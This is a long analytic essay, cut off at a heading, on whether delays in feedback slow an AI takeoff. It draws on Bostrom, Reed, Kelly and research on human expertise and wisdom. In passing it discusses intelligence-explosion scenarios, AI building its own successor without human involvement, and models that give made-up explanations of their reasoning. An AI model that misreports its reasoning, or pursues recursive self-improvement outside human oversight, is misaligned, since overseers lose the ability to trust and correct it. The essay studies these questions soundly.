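# Whether a fast-learning AI could gain good judgement quickly: the experience bottleneck in forecasts of AI takeoff

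## The argument and the forecasts it disputes

The experience bottleneck is an objection to forecasts of very fast progress in artificial intelligence. Its proponents say that a learner gains good judgement mainly by making decisions and seeing the results, which often take months or years to appear. Faster thinking does not shorten that wait, they argue, so an AI system that reasoned a thousand times faster than a person would still need much of the same calendar time to learn to choose well in the hardest cases. Judgement here means the ability to choose well where no known rule or quick check settles the question, as when a research director decides which of two promising projects to drop.

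### Takeoff and the intelligence explosion

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. The idea that this period might be short comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, likens human-level ability to a railway station that the train will probably pass without stopping. Good's argument assumes that more intelligence is enough to speed up machine design. In that paper, he did not ask whether design also needs experience that arrives slowly.

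Bostrom's fourth chapter gives the idea more structure. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of that chapter, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate one likely and could not exclude a slow one. His reasoning runs through a simple equation:

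rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. While people do most of the work, the effort hardly depends on how intelligent the system is. Past a point that Bostrom calls crossover, the system itself supplies most of the effort. If that effort is then proportional to the system's intelligence *I*, with a constant *c*, and recalcitrance *R* doesn't change, intelligence increases at the rate *cI/R*, which makes its growth exponential. If *R* falls, the growth rate itself rises. In these terms, the experience bottleneck is the claim that part of *R* comes from waiting that extra effort cannot shorten.

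Bostrom expected low recalcitrance, or little resistance to improvement, here because a capable AI could quickly read the whole internet and become much better as a result. One member of the reading group answered that fast reading yields theoretical knowledge, while the real learning comes from practice and its setbacks. The same reader guessed that a person needs some twenty years beyond adolescence to become a head hardware architect. This is an anecdote about human careers, but it contains most of the later argument. Kevin Kelly makes a similar point when he criticises "thinkism", the belief that thought alone drives progress.

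Recent forecasts mostly concern a software intelligence explosion, meaning accelerating AI progress driven by AI doing AI research while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. Better training methods can be found without building chip factories, using only human or AI researchers and the computing power to test their ideas. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. His forecast does not cover how fast AI would improve after that. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the sequence optimists expect. In their view, AI automates its own research, and within months it generates its own training material and finds a learning algorithm as efficient as a human's. It then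 learns one field after another, needing only a little real-world data to confirm that the algorithm works. Less than a year after automating its own improvement, it can transform the world. The scenario *AI 2027* has a similar timetable.

Bostrom calls a takeoff of that length moderate. Usage has since shifted, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. The disputed forecasts put the length of takeoff at a year or less, and this report uses "rapid takeoff" in that sense from here on.

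### How current models learn

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. Training begins with the network predicting, piece by piece, what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. Nobody writes in the rules of grammar or chemistry. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, explains, the network finds patterns in its examples and applies them to new material.

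Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model acts, for example by writing a program or working through a mathematical problem, and receives a score for the result. The algorithm then makes whatever led to a high score more likely next time. In a review of the year quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes training against scores that a computer can check automatically as the major new stage of 2025. Models trained this way began to break problems into intermediate steps without anyone showing them how. Karpathy also credits this stage with most of that year's progress, saying that companies kept their models about the same size and ran reinforcement learning for much longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise traces recent gains increasingly to training after the text stage and to extra computing power when models are used.

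The important factor for takeoff is how soon an attempt can be scored. A computer can test a program or check a formal proof in seconds, so a company can run a huge number of attempts in a week. The game-playing system AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, according to Transformer. Models practise in environments, which work like video games with a built-in score. Nobody has such an environment for deciding whether to enter a foreign market or end a ceasefire, because the score depends on what happens over the following years. Models read what historians and managers have written about such decisions in their training text, but they don't get to practise making them.

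### The four premises

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the experience bottleneck runs as follows.

1. Learners acquire good judgement from the outcomes of decisions.
2. For the decisions that matter most, outcomes arrive at speeds the learner cannot set.
3. Nothing else can stand in for those outcomes.
4. A rapid takeoff needs this judgement.

Therefore takeoff cannot be rapid.

Premise 1 is about learning, and the evidence for it comes largely from people. Someone might reject it by arguing that good judgement can come from instruction, or from reasoning well about what one already knows. Premise 2 is about the world. The feedback delay, which is the time between a decision and the outcome that shows whether it was good, depends for example on how fast a disease progresses or how soon a customer comes back. These things don't happen faster because the learner wants results sooner.

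The argument depends most on premise 3, which has to rule out every substitute for slow experience. A thousand copies of one system could make a thousand decisions at once and pool what they learn. A simulation could cover ten years in an afternoon. Archives record the outcomes of decisions other people made long ago, and a better learner might learn as much from three cases as a worse one does from three hundred. If any one of these works well enough in the fields that matter, waiting for outcomes would no longer determine how quickly AI gains good judgement. Premise 4 faces a different challenge, since AI might get very far on work that can be checked quickly, above all programming and mathematics, and need little slowly acquired judgement along the way.

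Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also depends on how long the delays are and how much judgement is left to gain. Learning may still be fast when the learner doesn't control its speed. A year has room for fifty one-week waits in sequence but not for one four-year wait. Takeoff starts, by definition, from AI of roughly human ability, which presumably already has some judgement. The argument therefore needs a further assumption, not included in premises 1 to 4, that going from there to far beyond any person requires many more slow outcomes in sequence, with each decision building on what the last one taught.

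For that reason, it helps to distinguish two versions of the conclusion. On the strong version, rapid takeoff does not happen, because waiting for outcomes makes reaching superhuman ability take more than a year, whatever the AI does. On the weak version, the need for experience either makes takeoff slower than forecast or limits rapid gains to some fields, so that AI might advance quickly in programming but remain a mediocre diplomat. The strong version requires premise 3 to hold almost without exception, whereas the weak version allows many exceptions, because a substitute that works for only some decisions still leaves a delay somewhere. Most sceptics seem to mean the weak version. According to Transformer, they expect the decisive steps to take "maybe five years, maybe 20, maybe longer", so their disagreement with the forecasts is mostly about timing.

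### Experiments, practice and data

People who doubt a rapid takeoff often run together three obstacles that have different remedies.

The time experiments take limits what anyone can know, however skilled. In Transformer's example, an AI might have to wait sixty years to learn which medicines slow ageing, and a perfect scientist would have to wait as long as a mediocre one. Both camps mostly accept this limit, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who otherwise expects very fast progress. The limit delays a superhuman AI's effects on the world, but not necessarily its arrival.

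A lack of practice limits skill, even for someone with plenty of time to prepare. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the research organisation GovAI, describes preparing for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours to play. He has weeks to plan and plenty of strategy advice to read, but by about the fifth minute he can no longer predict how the game will go, because he hasn't played enough games. Getting more practice doesn't always take long, though. If somebody programmed the rules and some competent opponents into a computer, a machine could play more games in a night than Reed will in his life.

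An AI can lack data because people have not recorded what they know. The staff of a chip factory, for example, have never written down much of their knowledge. A company could pay them to wear cameras and narrate their work, and AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. Recruitment and payment can ease the shortage, but not at once. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for several leading AI developers, told Transformer that environments for resisting attacks require experts in making such attacks, and that there are only so many of them to hire.

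The experience bottleneck applies to skills that a learner can practise only by making decisions whose results come late. Evidence about other obstacles is easily mistaken for evidence about this one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for instance, point to self-driving cars, which have taken decades where AlphaZero took hours. The comparison is a fair warning about moving from games to streets. But according to Transformer, the cars were held back by a shortage of safe practice, because safety and practicality limited how quickly each round of trials could proceed. Delayed feedback had little to do with it, since a driving decision usually shows its result within seconds or minutes.

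### Reed's statement of the argument

The fullest recent version of the argument is *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), an essay published on 7 May 2026. Reed warns at the start that he makes bombastic claims, often flippantly. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Reed argues in five steps that automating AI research will not quickly produce AI that is superhuman across the board.

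Reed argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and he points to AI's uneven abilities as evidence that this applies to AI too. A model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe, which he takes as a sign that models get good at what they have had the chance to practise, rather than improving through a single general ability. He adds that companies extend their models' skills piecemeal. Mechanize, which builds training environments, describes each one as a week's work by one engineer on one observed failure. Reed admits that reinforcement learning may carry over between tasks better than this suggests, but he would have expected the companies to show it by now, so this part of his argument rests on an absence of evidence. A reader of the essay objected that the ability to generalise sometimes appears suddenly once training passes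 a threshold, in which case slow progress so far would be a poor guide to future progress.

Reed next argues that AI companies lack the data for practising most tasks. The internet holds the work itself for programming, but only commentary and advice for most other work. Reed compares training on such material to teaching AlphaZero from chess commentary with no games. The most common rebuttal is that AI will become more sample-efficient, or able to learn more from less experience. Reed answers that if the relevant records do not exist, a learner that needs a hundredth of the usual amount is no better off. That reasoning is sound, but it is uncertain whether the records are entirely missing, and Reed calls his claim about the missing data partly a guess.

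Reed has two objections to the fourth step, simulation. The first is that an AI in a closed data centre could not tell whether simulated practice was improving its performance on real tasks. He reports that on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, the projects' own maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. This is his best evidence, because software is the easiest field to check, so the gap between scores and real value is probably wider elsewhere. The second objection, which he presents as more speculative and borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that customers' preferences come into being only when they choose, so a simulator has nothing to copy before an AI's product reaches the market. Even if this is right, it applies only to tasks whose success depends on what other people want, and has no obvious bearing on problems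 such as how a protein folds.

In the fifth step, Reed concludes that wide deployment has to come before general superintelligence, because outside programming, most of the data for superhuman ability will come only from using AI throughout the economy. He allows one alternative, in which AI companies rebuild parts of the economy themselves, but expects that to be slow and expensive too. He also considers an AI that leaves the data centre knowing little but learns superbly on the job. He replies that its makers would have had no varied set of real problems for finding out which learning method worked well.

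Of the four premises, Reed argues at length for 1 and 3 in the essay and much less for 2. He says that the contact with reality has to happen "in serial time", but most of his examples concern practice that nobody has had or records that nobody has kept, and he doesn't estimate how long the deployment would take. Because he exempts programming, he defends the weak version in the essay, with rapid gains confined to some fields. He went further when talking to Transformer, saying that AI research itself draws on skills that take real experience, such as research taste, the judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Even so, he described a delay of several years.

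Amodei and Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, disagree with Reed. Davidson thinks an AI with an efficient enough learning algorithm could learn mostly in digital environments and would need only a little real-world data. If he and Amodei are right, governments might have months to respond to a change that happened almost entirely inside data centres. If Reed is right, governments have years, the present policy focus on what AI companies do internally may be misplaced, and whoever holds records of real economic activity has more bargaining power than they realise.

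## What judgement is and how experience teaches it

Premise 1 of the experience bottleneck, that learners acquire good judgement from the outcomes of decisions, is far older than computers. In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that young people become good geometers and mathematicians, but nobody expects to find a young person with practical wisdom (*phronesis*, which some translators render as "prudence"). His reason is that practical wisdom deals with particular cases as well as general truths. People learn about particular cases through experience, which takes a long time to build up, so the young have little of it. The objects of mathematics exist by abstraction, so a bright pupil can grasp them without much experience.

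Aristotle gives the example of someone deliberating about water, who may go wrong by not knowing that heavy water is bad, or by failing to notice that the water in front of them is heavy. A teacher can pass on the general rule in a sentence. But Aristotle thinks recognising the case is closer to perception, rather like seeing that a figure is a triangle, and that systematic knowledge does not teach someone to do it.

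The young differ from the old in more than experience, though, since their minds are still maturing. Aristotle mentions the common belief that judgement comes with a particular age, which would make nature its cause. In the same passage he says that experience has given older people "an eye" with which they see correctly. Both explanations could be true of people, but only the one about experience has an obvious counterpart in AI. Aristotle also advises people to listen to the sayings of the experienced, even when these come without proof. If that advice is sound, a learner can get some of the benefit of experience without waiting for the outcomes itself.

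### Five abilities in one decision

Suppose a heart surgeon has an 84-year-old patient with a failing valve. Intelligence lets her work out what is going wrong from a combination of test results she has never seen before. Her knowledge includes the published survival rates for the operation, and her skill lets her replace the valve cleanly. She needs judgement to decide whether to operate on this patient, who also has weak kidneys and resembles nobody in the published trials. Wisdom is judgement plus a sound sense of what is worth aiming for and of the limits of one's own knowledge. A wise surgeon would ask whether the patient wants a longer life or an easier one, and call the family doctor who has known him for twenty years.

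Psychologists have mostly studied expertise, which cuts across these categories. In their research review *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler (2015) define it as knowledge of one field, acquired through experience or training, that leads to superior and repeatable performance. They contrast it with intelligence, or pure reasoning ability. Expertise carries over poorly between fields. They note that a chess player's ability to escape checkmate is unrelated to the ability to detect fraud. If AI learned the same way, it would need separate experience in each field, which would make the bottleneck worse.

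Intelligence also contributes to good judgement. In research that Larrick and Feiler review, people with higher scores on intelligence tests were less overconfident and less prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one had expected it. People who think more reflectively also did better on several standard decision problems. These advantages did not take years of experience to acquire. Premise 1 is therefore false if it means that good decisions come only from experience. The bottleneck argument has to rest on the weaker claim that experience supplies a part of good judgement that reasoning ability cannot replace.

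### When experience produces good judgement

The standard account of this part comes from Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitions failed, while Klein had studied professionals whose intuitions worked very well. After several years of discussion, they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that they agreed on when to trust an expert.

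Klein's best-known subjects were commanders of firefighting companies, who have to decide quickly and with poor information. The commanders usually thought of only one plan, though his team had expected them to compare two. They imagined carrying out the plan to see whether it would work, and if they found a fault, they changed it or moved on to another. They could do this because more than a decade of real and imagined fires had given them a large stock of patterns. Kahneman and Klein adopt the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". By one estimate, a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on the board.

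Such recognition is reliable only if the environment has regularities to learn. Kahneman and Klein call an environment highly valid if identifiable signs have a stable relationship to what happens next. For example, a burning building probably shows some sign before it collapses. An environment can be highly valid and still uncertain, as in poker, where any one good bet may lose but good bets make money over many hands. The learner also needs prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback to discover the regularities. When both conditions are met, Kahneman and Klein expect people with enough talent to become skilled.

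Some environments fail the validity condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts' long-term political forecasts for some fifteen years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible, and ask their readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. If nobody can learn to forecast politics decades ahead, an AI is not held back by lacking experience of it. The bottleneck applies to fields where regularities exist but only slow outcomes reveal them.

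People can't tell from their confidence which sort of field they are in. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school later showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt certain about each candidate.

### Kind and wicked environments

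The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if it gives clear and immediate feedback. In a wicked environment, feedback misleads people or is missing when they could use it. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them. Each new case strengthened his faith in his intuition.

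Weather forecasting is among the kindest professional environments for learning, because forecasters make a prediction every day and find out within a day whether it rained. According to Larrick and Feiler, when American forecasters put the chance of rain at 90%, it rained 90% of the time. People in general are right only about 70% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau sorted professions by whether research had found real expertise in them. Kahneman and Klein reproduce his lists, which are as follows.

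| What research had found | Professions |
|---|---|
| Experts perform well | livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Experts perform poorly | stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
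| Well at some tasks, poorly at others | nurses, physicians, auditors |

Most of the professions in the second row involve predicting what people will do. Admissions officers and personnel selectors learn the result of a choice months or years later, if ever, so the list fits the view that slow feedback prevents expertise. But it is weak evidence that delay is the cause, because human behaviour is hard to predict even when feedback is quick. Shanteau also found that experts did better when the thing they were judging stayed the same, as soil does. The first row also includes experts who get slow feedback. An insurance analyst may wait years for the claims on a policy, and astronomers have to wait for an orbit to finish. Presumably they still judge well because their fields have good records and their subject matter is regular.

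A better comparison holds the profession constant. Kahneman and Klein point out that finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts often get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements. Feedback on their long-term judgements, where they tend to be overconfident, is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delay, because the feedback is also sparse and ambiguous. More cases would fix the sparseness, and better analysis might clear up some of the ambiguity, but the only remedy for delay is to wait. Only the harm caused by delay is therefore evidence for the experience bottleneck.

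Still, there are good reasons to expect delay itself to do harm. It limits how often a learner can correct itself. In ten years a daily forecaster sees about 3,650 outcomes, each in time to influence the next forecast, while a manager who waits two years to see how each decision turns out can go through only five such rounds in sequence. Delay also makes feedback ambiguous, because other things happen in the meantime. Larrick and Feiler give the example of emergency room doctors, who see the immediate result of a treatment but rarely the long-term one. Even if they did hear how a patient was doing a year later, the patient's condition would reflect the combined effect of their own treatment, everyone else's, and the patient's behaviour.

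Some feedback never comes, however long the learner waits. Managers see how the people they hired turned out, but not the people they rejected, so they can't tell whether their criteria work. Shopkeepers who sell out learn that demand exceeded their stock, but not by how much. In an experiment with this structure, Feiler, Tong and Larrick found that people came to underestimate average demand, even though they had training in managing stock and were paid for accuracy. Ten more years of experience would probably not correct this error, but a clever learner could correct it on the first day by realising that sales figures leave out the customers who went away empty-handed, and allowing for them. The experiment therefore gives some support to both sides of the debate, since experience misled the participants but reasoning could correct the mistake.

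### Years that teach little

Good judgement takes more than time in a profession. Early studies found that experienced clinical psychologists diagnosed no better than their students, and Larrick and Feiler report that later reviews came to similar conclusions. Clinicians often never find out for certain whether a patient had the condition they diagnosed, so they may learn rather little even from thirty years of practice.

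People also stop improving in fields where feedback is good. Research on chess, music and medicine suggests that reaching the highest levels takes about ten years, or 10,000 hours, but that hours spent on easy cases add little. Most drivers improve for a while and then level off, and more commuting won't prepare them for a motor race. Further improvement takes what the psychologist Anders Ericsson called deliberate practice, which means working on a specific task chosen because it is unfamiliar and relevant to harder challenges ahead. The 10,000-hour figure is also only an average for people who reached the top, and some chess players have become grandmasters after 3,000 hours.

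A whole profession does not necessarily learn more from experience than its individual members do. Doctors practised bloodletting on an enormous number of patients over several centuries. They learned very little from the outcomes because they did not compare the patients they bled with similar patients they left alone.

Comparisons with simple formulas show how much experienced people fail to learn. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgements with mechanical ones based on statistics. The mechanical judgements were more accurate in 63 studies, about equally accurate in 65, and less accurate in 8. Part of the reason is that people are inconsistent. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from their scores on a personality test, and built a statistical model of how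 each clinician had weighed the scores. On new cases the model was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. The model was derived entirely from the clinician's own judgements, but it applied the same weights every time.

Goldberg's result is a problem for anyone who wants to use the slow development of human experts to predict that of AI. Some of the gap between a clinician's judgement and the best possible judgement comes from inconsistency rather than missing outcomes, and a machine could close that part by being consistent. But language models can give quite different answers to similar questions, so they don't automatically have this advantage.

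The link between age and wisdom is similarly loose. Research by Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, which Larrick and Feiler summarise, found that ageing makes people worse at some decisions, for example by leaving them more easily swayed by how a choice is worded. But older people had a more accurate sense of how much they knew, and were less inclined to persist with something because of what they had already spent on it, which the researchers attributed to experience. *Wisdom reconsidered*, a study that followed 499 North American adults for a year, casts doubt on the idea that wisdom is a fixed trait and supports the view that wise reasoning depends heavily on the situation. Participants described difficult events in their lives and rated how far they had, for instance, recognised the limits of their knowledge or looked for a compromise. Relying on these self-ratings is a real weakness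 in a study of self-knowledge.

### Informative outcomes instead of years

Experience improves judgement when it contains informative outcomes, meaning results that the learner sees and can trace back to a decision. Time alone is not enough. Clinicians had decades to think about their patients, but gained little from it without knowing how their diagnoses turned out. This strengthens the case for an experience bottleneck against the reply that an AI thinking a thousand times faster than a person would gain a thousand years of experience in a year, because the extra thinking would not itself supply informative outcomes.

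The same finding also weakens the case for a bottleneck by showing that human careers are a bad measure of the minimum wait. The estimate mentioned earlier, that a head hardware architect needs twenty years beyond adolescence, counts calendar time. Much of that time goes on sleep, routine work and decisions whose results nobody checks, all of which an AI could skip. The time left would depend on the feedback delays and on how many outcomes must come one after another, and neither can be worked out from the length of a career.

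People can also learn from other people's outcomes, and Larrick and Feiler stress that they do not learn everything by personal trial and error. Our ancestors learned which mushrooms were poisonous by suffering the effects, and their descendants know to avoid them. Medical schools teach students the results of thousands of past studies before they treat anybody. Even the intuitions of experts can sometimes be put into words. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but couldn't at first explain how they knew. Researchers asked them detailed questions about particular cases and identified a range of signs, some of them absent from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs seen in adults. The researchers then turned these signs into a course for new nurses, so that they did not have to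 rediscover them on the job.

This seriously qualifies premise 1. Somebody had to wait to see the outcomes, but other people can acquire the judgement without waiting themselves. But Larrick and Feiler hold that people learn best when they then practise what they have read and get prompt feedback. A student who has memorised the signs of infection still has to learn to recognise them in an actual baby, as Aristotle would have expected. Premise 3 therefore depends on how much of this practice an AI could get from records or in simulation.

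A learner can learn from an outcome only if the outcome informs its later decisions. In present AI systems this often fails to happen, for reasons unrelated to delay. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a paper proposing a framework for governing AI systems, points out that an agent with no lasting memory cannot remember its failures from one task to the next or learn why its earlier reasoning went wrong. Such an agent could make the same bad decision every day for a year. Engineers can fix this design defect by adding memory, so it is not evidence of how long a well-designed learner would have to wait for outcomes.

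### The parts of wisdom that experience may not teach

In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) apply research on human wisdom to AI. They treat wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analytic techniques can't solve. These techniques can fail because a problem involves values that nobody can put on a common scale, or because the choice will change what the chooser wants. They can also fail because nobody can list the possible outcomes, or because the situation is very different from any the chooser has faced.

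They distinguish object-level strategies, which produce a candidate answer, from metacognitive strategies, which are ways of managing one's own thinking. Many object-level strategies are rules of thumb, such as "prioritise family relationships". Others involve building a causal story about how a situation will develop. These strategies conflict, as do the proverbs "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost", each of which is sometimes good advice. People use metacognitive strategies to choose between them, for example by noticing that they are out of their depth, looking for another point of view or checking whether an answer makes sense. In one of their examples, a world-class cardiologist recognises that a junior colleague knows more than she does about a patient's history, and defers to him.

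Johnson and colleagues suspect that people learn object-level strategies mainly by trial and error and from one another, since what works varies so much between situations, but that metacognitive abilities are mainly evolved and built into the brain. They infer that experience alone probably won't be enough to teach AI metacognition. Training usually rewards a model's output, whatever reasoning led to it, so a model could learn to imitate a wise person's decisions without learning when to doubt its own. They add that current models may be unable to match people at metacognition however long they train, much as a squirrel would never learn to speak by listening to conversation.

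If Johnson and colleagues are right, premise 1 covers only part of wisdom, and the implications for takeoff depend on how AI acquires the rest. Inventing a new architecture may take a long time, but this is engineering work that faster AI research might shorten. Developers would have even less reason to wait if they could train metacognition directly. For example, Johnson and colleagues suggest teaching a model to identify situations that call for intellectual humility, and then teaching it how to act humbly in them. A model could practise both on written cases, without waiting for the outcomes of real decisions. However, Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their division between evolved and learned abilities is a starting assumption, and that culture and self-reflection also shape metacognition in people. It is unclear from their theory how much of an experienced person's caution is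 innate and how much comes from having been wrong.

### Learning what is worth aiming at

Learning from feedback requires an aim, because an outcome counts as a success or a failure only by some standard. A weather forecaster can use yesterday's rain to make her forecasts more accurate, but the rain is not evidence about whether accuracy is worth wanting. A learner that takes its standard as given will get better at meeting it without finding out whether the standard is a good one. Reinforcement learning has this limitation in a pure form, since nothing in the procedure tests whether the score rewards the right thing.

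Still, people do seem to learn about ends from experience. A lawyer may work for fifteen years to become a partner and then find that she does not care for it. She could learn this about her aim because she had other concerns, such as wanting an interesting life, and the achievement was disappointing when judged against them. Johnson and colleagues describe a mother, Willa, whose children are quarrelling bitterly about money. Drawing on her own life, she tells them to compromise now for the sake of their relationship later. Willa may well have learned from experience that quarrels over money do lasting damage. But her children will accept that the damage matters more than the money only if they already care about each other to some extent.

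A learner can therefore use outcomes to correct an aim in light of its deeper aims, but it probably cannot get its deepest aims from outcomes. If it cared only about profit, it could observe a thousand ruined families and learn that they were less profitable customers, without coming to care about their suffering. Some philosophers would reply that anyone who fully understood what it's like to suffer would have a reason to prevent it, so enough of the right experience would teach even the deepest aims. But watching outcomes from a distance may never provide that kind of experience.

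Johnson and colleagues propose giving AI the right strategies for reasoning instead of the "right" values, partly because people disagree about values and partly because today's values may be mistaken. They think people and AI should keep revising their principles and their judgements of particular cases until the two fit together. In a discussion of *Imagining and building wise machines* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter who works on similar ideas objects that metacognition keeps an AI from doing what it would itself consider wrong, but doesn't deal with an AI that wants things we consider wrong. The objection seems right as far as it goes. Part of Johnson and colleagues' reply is that people with wise metacognition are more cooperative and more oriented towards the common good. But those people already had human concerns, and there is little reason to assume the link would hold for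 a system without them.

The speed of takeoff depends more on judgement about means than on judgement about ends. An AI could become far better than people at reaching its goals without learning anything about which goals are worth pursuing, and the intelligence explosion Good described would work just as well for a machine with bad aims. Premise 4 is therefore probably false if it means that rapid takeoff requires wisdom in the full sense. The bottleneck argument is more plausible if it concerns choosing well among ways to reach a given end.

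### How wise are language models?

Language models are an unusual test of premise 1 because they learn most of what they know from text, without making the decisions it describes. If they still show good judgement, direct experience is less important than it appears from studies of people.

Large language models do well on tasks with correct answers. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) compared five models with human participants on decision tasks, using measures that included the number of correct matches. Four of the models did significantly better than the people, and the fifth did about as well. The models often used strategies very different from the humans' strategies. But tasks that an experimenter can mark for correctness test skill more than judgement.

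Moral advice has no such marking scheme, so researchers ask people what they think of it. Scientific American describes a study in which Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues had 900 people rate advice by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The raters found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This is evidence against premise 1, since GPT-4o had never had to live with the results of following any advice, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears. The raters judged how the advice read, without having to live with the results of following it, and a model trained on human approval is likely to be good at writing advice that reads well.

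A study led by Matthew Grizzard used a different standard, how closely a model could predict people's moral judgements. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), his team compared predictions by GPT-4o and an older model with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 situations. The predictions rose and fell with the human ratings but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to predict higher ratings for good acts, and lower ratings for bad acts, than people gave. Newer systems have since replaced both models. Agreement with average opinion is also a doubtful measure of wisdom, since a wise person will sometimes disagree with most people.

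A model's stated reasons offer some evidence of how it judges, but they aren't conclusive because, as Johnson and colleagues point out, models often make up explanations that do not match how they arrived at an answer. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, researchers describe asking leading models to judge the reliability of news headlines and justify their verdicts. People doing the same task referred to outside facts and previous events or experience, while the models' justifications reflected patterns of language, even when they reached similar verdicts. This is what one would expect if the models had learned to judge from text alone.

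Johnson and colleagues would start with the tests that psychologists use on people. According to an article carried by The Financial Gazette, Igor Grossmann, one of the group, asks participants to think aloud about social or political dilemmas. Psychologists then rate each answer on several dimensions, including whether the speaker recognises the limits of their knowledge, considers other perspectives and looks for a compromise. The group would give AI systems new and more detailed dilemmas, including ones that an AI agent might face itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Raters would mark the reasoning as well as the choice. This would be better than asking people which advice they like, but it would show only that a system reasons in the way that psychologists associate with wisdom, and a model trained on the psychologists' papers could learn to produce the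 right phrases.

People could tell whether the decisions were good only by seeing what happened when somebody acted on them. Johnson and colleagues conclude that tests beforehand are useful, but that "there is no substitute for interacting with the real world", and that AI should therefore enter it slowly. Even if a model picked up excellent judgement from its training text in an afternoon, people would still have to wait for results before deciding how far to rely on it in slow-moving matters.

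## Outcomes that arrive at a fixed speed

According to premise 2, the outcomes of the decisions that matter most arrive at speeds the learner cannot set. Kevin Kelly, founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued something close to this in "Thinkism", a late 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium. He attacked a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI works out within hours how artificial proteins fold, orders some from online laboratories, and two days later has a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

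Kelly argues that nobody yet has the data to cure cancer or stop ageing, and that thinking about data is no substitute for collecting it. Experiments on living things take days, months or years because cells run at their own pace. Similarly, he says, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. An AI could run a simulation of a cell quickly, but somebody would still have to check it against real cells, which would be no faster than before. Kelly does expect AI to speed up science, but not to produce instant results.

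Kelly is writing about discovery, but slow experiments also delay the kind of judgement that the experience bottleneck is about. Researchers learn which experiments are worth running partly by seeing how earlier ones turned out.

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, splits the dispute into two questions. One is how much information a mind needs to reach a given conclusion. It argues that people often have enough long before they notice. People made lenses for over two thousand years before anyone built a microscope, and ancient civilisations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded one flew in 1783. In one study, half the people recognised Napoleon from a picture of only 42 pixels.

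The lenses and balloons are fair evidence that knowledge can go unused for centuries, although in hindsight it is easy to overlook equally plausible ideas that didn't work. The portrait is weaker evidence. Viewers could recognise Napoleon from 42 pixels only because they had seen pictures of him before and had looked at faces all their lives.

The other question is whether experiments can run faster. *Think Twice* suggests speeding up each experiment, getting more information out of it, running many in parallel, and choosing the most useful ones first. Robots could already test 1,536 chemical compounds at once when the reply appeared. These are sensible proposals, and the rest of the dispute is largely about how much they would help. The reply also makes a much stronger claim, that a mind running ten million times faster than ours would soon make the wisdom of a ninety-year-old look childlike.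 But a 20-hour bacterial culture would give such a mind one new result after a wait equivalent to 23,000 years for us.

### What faster thinking can gain

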